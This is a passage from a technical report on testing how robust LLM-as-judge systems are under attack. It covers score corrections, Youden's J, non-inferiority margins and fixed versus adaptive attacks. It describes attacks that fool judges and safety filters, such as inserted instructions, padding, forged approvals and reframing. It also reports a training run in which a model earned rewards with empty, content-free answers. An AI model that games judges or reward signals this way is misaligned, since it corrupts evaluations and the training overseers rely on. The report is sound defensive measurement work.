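| Raw score | 58% | 42% | 66% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Basic prediction-powered | 60% | 44% | 68% |
| PPI++ | 60% | 47% | 66% |

Rogan-Gladen is the best method in the middle column and the worst in the last one. None of the methods recovers the true value under attack, because the calibration set contains no attacked answers.

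Calibrating on attacked answers solves the problem in principle, since (66 − 30) / (100 − 30 − 10) gives 60%. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses. A tester could do the same for clean and attacked answers, but only if they can tell them apart. Otherwise, people can label a random sample of current submissions, which will contain attacks in their usual proportion. This correction stays valid until attackers change their methods or how often they attack.

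### Youden's J and a reversed comparison

The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups, called Youden's J:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. WildGuard's J was 0.86 on Eiras and colleagues' original responses and fell to 0 under the padding attack that made it pass every response.

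The formula for the reported score can be rewritten as

reported score = false acceptance rate + J × true accuracy

J is the share of a real difference between two systems that appears in their reported scores. With a J of 0.8, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8, and with a J of 0.6 it appears as 6. A low J also makes corrected scores unstable, because the correction divides by J.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model whose answers the judge grades, and the difference in J between models. A tester can do the same for clean and attacked answers, but should also publish both error rates, because an attack can change the reported score without changing J. If an attack raised false acceptance from 10% to 20% and lowered false rejection from 10% to zero, J would stay at 0.8 while the reported score in the example rose from 58% to 68%.

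Fiedler shows that a correction can fail badly when J differs between two models. He had two judges grade the answers that Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B gave to MMLU-Pro biology questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer letter and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6% and Qwen's was 71.8%, a gap of 4.8 points.

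Fiedler estimated the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models. This imitates a developer who has labels for an existing model's answers and wants to avoid labelling a new model's.

| Method | Gemma's lead, judge Mistral Large | 95% interval | Gemma's lead, judge Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 | −11.5 |
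| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 | +13.7 |

The raw comparison had the wrong sign, and the shared correction made the error much larger. Mistral Large rejected 25% of Gemma's right answers but only 1% of Qwen's, so the error rates measured on Qwen's answers did not apply to Gemma's. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. PPI++ got the sign right but exaggerated the lead. Nobody was trying to mislead the judges, but an attacker who changes a judge's error rates on one system's answers could cause the same kind of reversal.

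On maths questions, the warning signs were weaker. Mistral Large's J was 0.12 lower for Gemma than for Qwen, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.02, so the difference was not statistically significant. Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A tester who took the non-significant difference as proof that J was the same for both models would have trusted this result. Fiedler therefore calls J and the change in J warning signals, not acceptance criteria.

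### "Not significant" does not mean "robust"

A small test can miss a real drop in a judge's performance, so finding no significant drop doesn't show that the judge is robust. To support a claim of robustness, the tester needs a tolerance margin (the largest drop they will accept) and evidence that the true drop is smaller.

A non-inferiority test does this by reversing the usual starting assumption. It assumes that the drop is at least as large as the margin, and the judge passes only if the data contradict this. At the 5% level, the rule is

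measured drop + 1.645 × standard error < tolerance margin

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the test is one-sided. The table applies a 3-point margin to four invented judges.

| Judge | Pairs | Harmful flips | Lucky flips | Drop | Upper limit | Significant drop? | Within margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 3 | 2.0 | 6.6 | No | Not shown |
| B | 4,000 | 240 | 160 | 2.0 | 2.8 | Yes | Yes |
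| C | 2,000 | 52 | 48 | 0.2 | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| D | 1,000 | 120 | 30 | 9.0 | 11.0 | Yes | No |

Judges A and B have the same measured drop. A would look better on a significance test alone because its drop is not statistically significant, but only B has evidence that its drop is tolerable.

An equivalence test also rejects a judge that improves too much. The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether an LLM can replace a human annotator. The test uses non-inferiority because an equivalence test would reject an LLM that made the annotations more consistent.

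A non-inferiority test also suits false acceptance, because a fall in the number of bad answers a judge passes is not a problem, provided that the tester checks false rejection separately. When an alteration should make no difference to accuracy, a large improvement is a warning sign. The reward model whose accuracy rose by 22 points after Wu and colleagues added the same comment to both answers would pass a non-inferiority test but fail an equivalence test.

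Even an equivalence test can miss instability, because verdicts that flip from right to wrong can be offset by others that flip from wrong to right. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared language models with versions compressed to save memory. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 of 1,707 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different items right. A tester who cares about individual verdicts needs a separate margin for the flip rate.

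### How many items a margin requires

Singh gives a formula for the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing if the true drop is zero. With f as the share of verdicts that flip and M as the margin, both as fractions,

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × f / M²

| Margin | Pairs needed if 10% of verdicts flip | Pairs needed if 20% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,180 | 12,370 |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 3,090 |
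| 3 points | 690 | 1,370 |
| 5 points | 250 | 495 |

If the judge does degrade a little, M in the formula becomes the margin minus the true drop, because the test has to distinguish the two. With a 3-point margin and a true drop of 1 point, the tester needs as many pairs as for a 2-point margin with no true drop.

The formula fits a one-sided non-inferiority test, although Singh presents it as one for equivalence tests. An equivalence test has to pass on both sides, and it has a 60% chance of doing so with the number of pairs the formula gives. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 39% more pairs.

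Only bad outputs can be falsely accepted, so testing a margin for false acceptance requires enough of them. If no verdict flips, 59 bad outputs are enough to rule out a 5-point rise. Eiras and colleagues used 50, which would narrowly fail to rule out a 5-point rise for WildGuard even if the added instruction flipped none of its verdicts on harmful responses.

### Choosing the margin before the test

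Anyone who sees the results first can choose a margin that the judge meets. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. A test with no margin set in advance can still be reported soundly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins from its own data, but calls them "exclusion bounds" and uses them to show which effects the data rule out, without claiming that the remaining effects are negligible.

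IMDA allows testers to change a threshold after testing if they have a good reason, such as another safeguard that catches some of the errors. They should then publish both thresholds so that readers can see whether the judge met the original one.

Margins in related research vary widely. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance and repeated the analysis with 3 and 7. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives 0.01 as a typical margin for responses on a scale from 0 to 1, which is five times as strict. Neither paper designed its margin for judges under attack.

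Others take the margin from human disagreement. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets it at a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the natural variation among annotators. Omar and colleagues measure how much agreement falls when an LLM replaces one annotator on a small panel, and by default allow disagreement to grow by a tenth:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

With the standard panel size, the margin is 0.02 when human agreement is 0.8 and 0.07 when it is 0.3. A wider margin at low agreement makes sense for replacing annotators, because nobody can expect an LLM to agree with people who disagree with each other. It is less suitable for attacks, because it would allow the largest drops on subjective tasks, where errors are also hardest to spot.

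A margin proportional to the judge's own error rate would be worse, because it would allow a less accurate judge to degrade more. If false acceptance could grow by a tenth, the rate could rise by only 0.2 percentage points for a judge that passes 2% of bad answers, but by 5 points for one that passes 50%.

### Leaderboards, training rewards and safety filters

On a leaderboard, inflated scores do damage by making the ranking wrong. If one of the 20 systems in the earlier example attacks the judge, the average score across all systems rises by only 0.4 points, but the attacker's score rises by 8. The margin should therefore be based on a single entrant that attacks every answer, without the allowance for partly attacked submissions.

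Suppose an honest system has true accuracy h and a weaker one that attacks the judge has true accuracy a. With J measured on clean answers and false rejection unchanged, the attacker moves ahead if

rise in false acceptance > J × (h − a) / (1 − a)

If a judge has a J of 0.8, its false positive rate on the answers of a system with a true accuracy of 50% must rise by more than 16 points before that system overtakes one with 60%. For a system with 58%, a rise of about 3.8 points is enough. A leaderboard that ranks close rivals therefore needs a tight limit on this rise, but it could accept a looser one if it reported broad tiers instead of exact ranks.

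In training, the damage depends on what the model can gain. Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the model succeeds on 20% of honest attempts at a task and both of the judge's error rates are 10%, its average reward for trying is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

A worthless response earns more than an honest attempt if it passes more than 26% of the time. On a task where the model succeeds 5% of the time, that threshold is 14%, so hard tasks need the strictest limit on how often worthless responses pass. Zhao and colleagues' worthless responses passed up to 80% of the time with some judges, and would earn more than honest attempts on most tasks.

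Even a rise below the break-even point can be harmful, because a model may learn to add misleading text to an honest attempt. Any reliable gain rewards this, so no positive margin is clearly safe. An average over several attacks is a poor guide because training can concentrate on whichever one works best. The tester can set a limit for the worst known attack and keep checking samples by hand during training, since the model may find a new one.

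For a safety filter, the number of harmful outputs that get through matters more than the percentage. Suppose a service produces a million responses a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and every harmful one carries an attack. If the attack raises false acceptance from 2% to 7%, the filter passes 70 harmful responses a day instead of 20. The operator can calculate a margin from the number of extra failures it will accept:

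largest acceptable rise = extra harmful outputs tolerated / harmful outputs attempted

Tolerating ten more false acceptances a day sets the margin at a 1-point rise in the false acceptance rate. A 5-point rise would lower this filter's overall accuracy by only 0.005 points, so a margin set on accuracy would be useless.

Attackers can also try again. If attempts are independent, a 2% chance of getting past the filter becomes 18% over ten attempts, and a 7% chance becomes 52%. A higher success rate per attempt is therefore more acceptable if the filter blocks users after a few failures than if it allows unlimited attempts.

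For the most serious content, IMDA recommends a "hard-gate", meaning the app must have no failures on the benchmark. It adds that an app that passes may still fail in rare cases.

| Use | What the margin should limit | Example from above |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | Gain for one entrant that attacks every answer | 3.8-point rise for systems 2 points apart |
| Training reward | Reward for the most profitable attack | Below 26% acceptance of worthless answers if honest attempts succeed 20% of the time |
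| Safety filter | Extra harmful outputs that get through | 1-point rise for ten more a day |

### Should there be a universal threshold?

The main argument against a single threshold for all judges is that the same drop matters more in some uses than in others. A 5-point rise in false acceptance could leave a leaderboard's broad tiers unchanged, but at a large service it could let through 50 more harmful responses a day. Even on one benchmark, the same rise inflates a weak system's score more than a strong one's.

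A universal threshold would also require a standard way to measure the drop. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (2026) surveyed 24 recent papers and found that they rarely explained their choice of metric or how they handled ties and invalid outputs. Earlier sections gave examples where such choices changed a result by tens of points. The threshold would have to specify the attacks too, or a developer could pass by testing only weak ones.

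Letting developers choose their own margin has not worked well in the nearest comparable field, where none of Singh's 16 claims came with one. A developer who can choose any margin has an incentive to choose a loose one. A shared threshold would let buyers compare products without redoing the analysis and give small organisations a starting point.

A default that users can change, like the one in Litmus, is a reasonable compromise. A standards body could publish default margins for a few common uses, along with the test items and attacks, and require anyone who departs from them to explain why before testing. It could also require every judge's J to stay above zero under realistic attacks, whatever the use, because a judge that fails this gives no useful information about the attacked answers, and relying on its verdicts on them can't be justified.

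## Choosing categories and combining results across them

A judge can stay within its tolerance margin on average and still far exceed it on one task or under one attack. Dividing the results by task and attack shows where the errors are, but each group then has fewer items, and a tester who divides the same results in many ways will find some alarming groups by chance. It is best to choose the groups, and the rule for combining their results, before running the test.

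### Four ways to divide results

Dividing results by type of attack helps a developer decide which attacks to defend against. RobustJudge's seven attacks on JudgeLM-13B succeeded 62% of the time on average, the lowest average among the ten judges that Li, Xu and colleagues compared. But the success rates of individual attacks ranged from 27% to 96%, so the judge resists some far better than others.

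Separate results for each task show where a judge is fit for use. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on tasks such as blocking harmful requests and spotting phishing emails. It also tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities instead of text. Of the harmful items a judge flags on clean input, the paper's attack success rate is the share it passes under attack, so it is a harmful flip rate for harmful items. The table shows one attack on each task, with 100 harmful items per task. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

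| Judge | Harmful requests: success of a reframing attack | Phishing emails flagged, clean | Phishing: success of forged approvals | Phishing emails still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 9% | 62 | 29% | 44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 64 | 33% | 43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% | 61 | 28% | 44 |
| Three GLM judges | 15% to 28% | 77 to 81 | 8% to 11% | 69 to 75 |

Jev has the lowest attack success rate on harmful requests, while the GLM judges are clearly best on phishing. The two columns involve different attacks, so the task may not explain all of the change in ranking. But the same kind of forged approval got none of the harmful requests past Jev and 19% to 24% of the phishing emails it had flagged, which suggests that the task matters. The reframing results are harder to interpret because the reframed message asks for much less than the original request, and Li, Huang and colleagues point out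 that passing it isn't necessarily a mistake.

A third option is to divide results by the source of the judged text, usually the model that wrote it. The source can matter as much as the attack, and the two can interact. For example, *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that the HarmBench judge was 45% accurate on one model's responses to plain requests and 58% accurate on another's. Plain requests were among the hardest cases to judge for the first model and easier for the second, so an average over models would not describe either one accurately.

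The fourth division is by kind of error, starting with separate columns for false acceptances and false rejections. Some tasks allow finer categories, such as right verdicts given for wrong reasons.

A scheme made for another purpose may not help here. Al Masoud and colleagues sort research by the judge's role: a target of attacks, a tool for attackers, a defence or an evaluator. This is sensible for organising papers, but nearly every measurement of degradation would fall into the group that treats the judge as a target.

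### What makes a scheme usable

Testers should assign items to categories based on the items themselves, not on how the judge handled them. If a tester defines "hard items" as those the judge got wrong, the judge's accuracy on them will be zero whatever the attack does. Someone who hasn't seen the verdicts should be able to sort the items and get nearly the same groups.

The tester also needs a rule for attacks that fit more than one category. RobustJudge's strongest attack combines several simpler ones, so it could count under each of them. Giving it its own category avoids counting the same verdicts several times. If items appear in more than one group, the tester can still publish results for each group, but should calculate the total from the original list of items.

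Each group also has to be large enough to support a conclusion. For a rate p, a 95% interval of plus or minus M needs roughly

n = p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / M)²

items. A rate of 30% takes about 80 items for an interval of ±10 points and about 320 for ±5. Crossing two divisions multiplies the number of groups, so five attacks and four source models already make 20 combinations.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* cut HarmBench's 400 requests to 100 and used only five attacks, so that people could label at least 105 responses for every combination of attack and model. Its balanced set for testing the judges averages about 137 responses per combination. At that size, the gap between 45% and 58% has an interval of about ±12 points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance.

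When a group turns out too small to support a conclusion, the tester can merge it with a related one under a rule written beforehand, or publish only the counts. A tester who checks every group for significance also needs to correct for multiple comparisons.

### RobustJudge by task

Li, Xu and colleagues report RobustJudge's pairwise attack success rate for eight tasks, averaged over three attacks and four judges. This rate is how often a judge fails to choose the reference answer. The last column is a rough 95% margin for a single judge under a single attack, calculated from the number of items. The margin would be somewhat narrower if the two answer orders often gave different verdicts.

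| Task | Items | Pairwise attack success | Margin for one judge and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summarization | 300 | 74.0% | ± 5 points |
| Text summarization | 300 | 69.6% | ± 5 |
| Code generation | 300 | 61.7% | ± 6 |
| Code translation | 300 | 44.9% | ± 6 |
| Machine translation | 600 | 35.3% | ± 4 |
| Knowledge questions | 134 | 28% to 31% | ± 8 |
| Mathematics | 98 | 28% to 31% | ± 9 |
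| Logical reasoning | 56 | 28% to 31% | ± 12 |

The paper numbers its tasks inconsistently. Its main text and list of datasets match the table above, but its chart key swaps code summarization and code generation. The 74.0% and 61.7% figures may therefore be assigned to the wrong tasks.

The reasoning set has only 56 items, so its measured attack success rate is imprecise. If an attack succeeded on 17 of them, the measured rate would be 30%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 43%. The gap between reasoning and mathematics would have a margin of about ±15 points, and the bottom three tasks are less than 3 points apart, so nobody can rank those three from this test. The gap between them and summarization is about 40 points, which is far too large to be due to chance.

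Li, Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of judgment involved. Summaries are partly a matter of taste, so a judge may mistake a superficial trick for quality, whereas a maths answer is right or wrong. This is plausible, but the pairwise rate has no baseline from clean input, which could exaggerate the pattern. A reference summary may not be much better than the poor one, or may look worse because it is short, so judges could prefer the poor one even without an attack.

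The choice of judge matters even more than the task. In mathematics, the average over the three attacks is 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% for Mistral-7B, and this gap is wider than the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks. An average of about 30% for mathematics therefore predicts neither model's result well.

### CoC-Seduce, a test that crosses its categories

RobustJudge's tasks differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what causes a difference in their results. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen et al., 2026) introduces CoC-Seduce, a benchmark that varies its categories more systematically. It uses a tabletop role-playing game in which players describe what their characters do, and an adjudicator, here an LLM, decides whether the action succeeds automatically or needs a dice roll. Players have a reason to talk the adjudicator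 out of the roll, because a roll can fail.

The benchmark covers 16 skills, such as climbing and first aid, in four settings. Each action appears in four styles: a plain statement, a claim of expertise, a spurious argument that the action is bound to work, and a description that leaves out the risks. Three language models wrote separate sets of items, which experienced players then checked and corrected. Twenty-two models judged the resulting 5,376 items.

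Most items describe actions that need a roll. Letting one of these succeed automatically is a false acceptance. The table shows how much the average false acceptance rate varies under each division.

| Division | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 8.4% (modern city) | 10.4% (ancient China) | 2.0 points |
| Style | 3.6% (plain) | 17.1% (spurious argument) | 13.4 |
| Writer of the items | 2.1% (GPT-5.4) | 17.0% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 14.9 |
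| Adjudicator | 2.8% (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 21.2% (GPT-5.4) | 18.4 |

Setting makes little difference, which would have been hard to know without testing it. A later version could drop three of the four settings and include more items in each style instead.

The styles allow a paired comparison because all four versions describe the same action. GPT-5.4's false acceptance rate rises from 8.3% on plain statements to 43.1% on spurious arguments. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's rises from 0.1% to 21.7%, so testing only plain statements would have made it look almost perfect.

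The comparison between writers is harder to interpret because each model also invented its own situations. In the plain style, the false acceptance rate is 6.7% on Gemini's items and 0.3% on GPT-5.4's. The published averages imply rates of about 20.4% and 2.7% for the three persuasive styles combined, which are increases of about 14 and 2 points. Gemini's situations were evidently harder to judge, and its persuasive versions also added more errors. A tester who used only GPT-5.4's items would have concluded that current models hardly have a problem.

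It can also be hard to tell which category an item belongs to. Reviewers rewrote some of the statements meant to leave out the risks because those statements were too similar to the plain ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the difference can still be subtle, which may be one reason the style that leaves out risks has the smallest effect of the three.

Error rates also differ by kind of error. One item in seven describes a routine action that needs no roll, and the models called for one in only 0.08% of these cases. The overall error rate of 7.95% includes these easy items, so it is lower than the 9.26% average false acceptance rate. If half the items had been routine, the same behaviour would have produced an overall rate of about 4.7%. Only eight of the 16 skills have routine items, so the benchmark can't measure whether models call for unnecessary rolls on the other eight.

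A third kind of error is asking for a roll on the wrong skill. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has the lowest false acceptance rate, does this in 7.0% of the cases where it correctly asks for a roll. GPT-5.4, which has the highest, does it in 3.3%.

Crossing every division at once leaves very small groups. Actions that need a roll split into 768 combinations of skill, setting, style and writer, with six items in each, so one item moves a combination's rate by 17 points. The benchmark works because each published comparison pools over most of the other divisions. A single style, for example, has 1,152 items that need a roll.

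The persuasive styles are ways players naturally talk, and nobody optimised them against the models. The results therefore don't indicate how the models would perform against a determined attacker.

### Micro-averages, macro-averages and expected use

There are three common ways to turn results for several categories into one figure. A micro-average pools all the items, so a large category counts for more, as in reWordBench. A macro-average takes the plain average of the category results, so each category counts equally. A weighted average uses weights that the tester chooses, ideally the share of each category in real use:

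combined drop = sum over categories of (weight × drop in that category), with weights that add up to 1

Suppose two judges take a test with 900 translation items and 100 maths items.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop in translation | 4 points | 6 points |
| Accuracy drop in maths | 20 | 8 |
| Micro-average | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Macro-average | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| Weighted for a service with 30% maths | 8.8 | 6.6 |

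Judge A looks more robust by the micro-average, and Judge B by the other two measures. A has the smaller drop as long as maths makes up less than a seventh of the work. A comes out ahead on the micro-average only because 10% of the test is maths, a share that may just reflect how many maths questions were easy to find.

Categories often differ in size. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), which tests whether persuasive language sways judges of maths solutions, took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, but one of them, AMC, had only 40. If the other five supplied 100 each, AMC would have a weight of 7% in a micro-average and 17% in a macro-average. In RobustJudge, three of the eight tasks test knowledge and reasoning, and together they hold 14% of the items. Its micro-average attack success rate is about 50% and its macro-average is about 47%, so the choice of average matters little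 there.

A macro-average gives the smallest categories more influence, and with it their noise. If the categories contain different items, then

standard error of the combined drop = √[sum of (weight² × standard error²)]

If 20% of verdicts flip in both categories, Judge A's micro-average is 5.6 ± 2.7 points and its macro-average is 12.0 ± 4.2. Most of the macro-average's extra uncertainty comes from the 100 maths items. A tester who plans to weight categories equally should use roughly the same number of items in each.

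Macro-averages also depend on the category boundaries. Splitting translation into six language directions would give it six times the weight of maths, and Judge A's macro-average would fall from 12.0 to about 6.3 even if its drop were the same in all six.

Weights from expected use avoid both problems, and they can also reverse a ranking based on real data. These are the false acceptance rates of two of the best adjudicators in CoC-Seduce, with invented shares for a group of players who rarely argue with the adjudicator:

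| Style | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Share in benchmark | Share in this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 0.7% | 0.9% | 25% | 50% |
| Claim of expertise | 5.6% | 0.9% | 25% | 30% |
| Spurious argument | 3.0% | 9.4% | 25% | 10% |
| Risks left out | 2.0% | 3.3% | 25% | 10% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 (2.8% against 3.6%) when the categories have equal shares, as in the benchmark, but Claude Sonnet 5 is ahead (2.0% against 2.5%) when they have this group's shares.

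Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat such weights as part of the threat model. In their account, an attack success rate estimates a quantity that depends on what counts as success, the mix of goals attackers pursue, and the conditions under which attackers work. Two rates based on different mixes of goals estimate different quantities, and collecting more data won't make them comparable.

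Expected use is hard to estimate for attacks. A developer can count how many submissions involve maths, and can reasonably weight tasks by their share of use. Weighting attacks by their past frequency assumes that attackers won't adapt, but they change methods once they find one that works. A developer who has no usage data can publish the category results and let readers apply their own weights.

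### The average, the worst attack and any success

There are three common ways to combine results across attacks. Suppose a tester tries each of K attacks on every item. The average success rate suits an attacker who picks one attack at random. The worst-attack rate, the highest of the K success rates, suits an attacker who knows which attack works best overall and always uses it. The any-success rate, the share of items on which at least one attack works, suits an attacker who can keep trying on the same item and can tell when an attempt has succeeded.

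The any-success rate always lies between two limits:

highest single rate ≤ any-success rate ≤ sum of all K rates (or 100%, if that is lower)

The any-success rate, the share of items on which at least one attack succeeds, depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same items. Suppose ten attacks each succeed on 10% of items. If they all succeed on the same items, the any-success rate is 10%. If they succeed independently, it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The average and worst-attack rates are 10% in both cases, so neither reflects the difference.

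Adding an attack to the list can never lower the any-success rate and usually raises it, so a judge tested with 50 attacks will tend to look worse than the same judge tested with five. The rate is almost meaningless unless it is reported with the number of attacks, K. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

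The worst-attack rate also tends to rise with K, partly by chance. If ten attacks all have a true success rate of 10% and the tester tries each on 100 items, the highest measured rate will be about 15% on average, assuming the errors are independent. To avoid this upward bias, the tester can find the worst attack on one half of the items and measure its success on the other half.

### Ten answers without content

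Zhao and colleagues show how these measures can disagree. After a model in their training run earned rewards with empty phrases, they tested judges on ten answers that contain no solution. Four were blank or a single punctuation mark, and six were stock phrases in various languages that announce a solution. The judge also saw the correct answer each time, and every acceptance was a false acceptance.

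The table compares two judges on a dataset of questions from many subjects. General-Verifier is a model trained to check answers, and Qwen2.5-7B is a small general-purpose model. The paper doesn't report any-success rates, so the last column is derived from the limits above.

| Judge | Average of ten | Worst of ten | Possible any-success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 26.7% | 27% to 46% |
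| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% | 16% to 90% |

General-Verifier is better on average but worse on the worst input. It accepted eight of the ten answers less than 1% of the time, but it accepted the other two, one of them blank, 26.7% and 17.3% of the time. The average spreads these two failures over ten inputs, but for a training reward the worst input matters more than the average.

The ranking of judges also varied by dataset. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, OpenAI's o1 accepted the empty answers 17.6% of the time on average, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet accepted them 4.7% of the time. On problems from AIME, a harder maths competition, the rates were 0.4% for o1 and 28.2% for Claude.

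A remedy can likewise improve one measure and worsen another. Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to reason step by step and took a majority vote over five verdicts. The model's average false acceptance rate over all five datasets fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but its worst rate rose from 90.9% to 97.0%. On the many-subject dataset the average fell from 51.4% to 5.3%, while on GSM8K it rose from 87.6% to 95.5%. A developer who tested only on the many-subject dataset would have thought the problem almost solved.

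Of these models, the leading ones at the time were GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which newer versions have since replaced. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) repeated the test on open models such as Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.3-70B. Averaged over six general-purpose judges, at least one of the ten answers passed on 54% to 72% of questions in three datasets and on 97% in GSM8K.

The two experiments don't fully agree. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted a blank answer on 66.8% of questions from the MATH dataset. Li, Wu and Liu report an any-success rate of 0.00% for the same judge, dataset and ten answers, but the any-success rate can't be lower than the rate for any single answer. The setups must have differed, perhaps in the prompt or the exact form of the answers, so figures from one paper are a poor baseline for the other.

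Li, Huang and colleagues made the closest measurements for the leading models of late 2026, but they used other attacks. Telling the judge to ignore its instructions, or giving it an excuse for the request, got at most 6% of flagged harmful requests past any of the models. The LLM judges changed 4% to 9% of their verdicts when shown the same input again, so most of these results are no larger than the judges' own inconsistency. The 56% for GPT-6 Astra under reframing shows that current models are still sensitive to some changes, but not whether they would accept an empty answer.

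### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The ten empty answers are a fixed attack, because the tester writes the list once and uses it on every judge. In an adaptive attack, the attacker observes how the judge or its defences respond and adjusts the attack. A developer can train a judge to resist a published list without making it robust to other attacks, so a good result against fixed attacks may not last.

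Zhao and colleagues trained their own judge to resist empty answers by adding 20,000 examples of opening sentences without a solution, all labelled as wrong. None of the ten test answers was among them. The 7B version accepted the ten answers 0.1% of the time on average, and at most 2.9%. Li, Wu and Liu then used a program to search for short texts that fool other judges, and tested those texts on Zhao and colleagues' judge. At least one of the texts fooled it on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset. Omni-Judge's false acceptance rate rose from almost zero with the original ten answers to over 96% with the new texts on three of the four datasets.

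Part of this increase comes from the number of attempts. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, at least one of the ten original answers worked on 68.0% of questions, and at least one of the 936 texts from the search worked on 99.9%. To show that the searched texts are better than the original ten, a tester would have to compare sets of equal size. The median success rate of a single searched text was 30.3%.

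*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judges used in training, calls the rates above 90% an upper bound. In that test, the text replaced the whole answer. In a more realistic test, where the text followed a wrong solution, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for Llama-based judges and at most 23% for judges based on Qwen and Gemma.

Adaptive attacks have a similar effect on defences that protect models from instructions hidden in the text they read. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rate of the most successful attack on each defence. With Qwen3-4B as the protected model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points. Some defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones. Because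 of the cost, the adaptive tests used only 40 cases per model, all chosen from cases where the model was vulnerable. The results therefore don't estimate how often the attacks would work on ordinary cases, and for a single defence, a rate of about 42% on 40 cases has a margin of error of around ±15 points.

Adaptive attacks aren't always stronger than fixed ones. Li, Huang and colleagues' adaptive search succeeded against GPT-6 Astra on 11 of 50 harmful requests (22%), while their fixed reframing attack succeeded on 56% of the requests that model had flagged. The two sets of requests differ, but a gap this large suggests that the search missed the best approach. In Li, Xu and colleagues' RobustJudge, too, a fixed combination of simple attacks beat every attack that used a search. They note that they limited each search to a set number of steps, so their results describe attackers with limited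 computing power. They left attackers who know the judge's defences to future work.

For this reason, a tester should run both kinds of attack and report the result of the more successful one for each judge, along with the attack budget. The budget covers how many versions the attacker could try per item, how many times it could query the judge, and what it learned from each reply. An attacker who sees only pass or fail has a weaker search than one who sees a score. The tester should also say whether the search used the test items themselves. If it used separate items, the result measures how well the attack transfers and is usually lower.

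Even when judges are tested with equal query budgets, the same number of queries can take much less time against one judge than another. Jev replies in about 0.7 seconds, compared with 4 to 24 seconds for the LLM judges, and Li, Huang and colleagues report that an adaptive search runs about eight times faster against it. The search got 10% of its 50 harmful requests past Jev and 22% past GPT-6 Astra, but with so few requests that gap could be due to chance. An attacker limited by time instead of queries could make roughly eight times as many attempts against Jev, which might shrink or eliminate its apparent advantage.

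Some adaptive tests are too expensive to run. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which tests combinations of jailbreak defences, reports results from attackers who know the defence they face and names the one defence for which an adaptive attack was too expensive. Without that note, readers could mistake a low attack success rate against that defence for evidence of robustness.

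## What a complete report contains

The 1,000 invented pairs from earlier sections can illustrate a full report. Suppose the tester divided them into four categories of 250 and altered each pair in one way: inserting an instruction to the judge, padding an answer with extra text, adding a false claim of authority, or changing the formatting. The tester set a tolerance margin of 5 points for each category before running the test.

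| Category | Harmful flips | Lucky flips | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Drop | 95% interval | Against the 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted instructions | 62 | 4 | 84.8% | 61.6% | 23.2 | 17.5 to 28.9 | Exceeds it |
| Padding | 30 | 8 | 86.0% | 77.2% | 8.8 | 4.1 to 13.5 | Clear drop, may or may not exceed it |
| False authority | 20 | 9 | 84.0% | 79.6% | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.6 | Unresolved |
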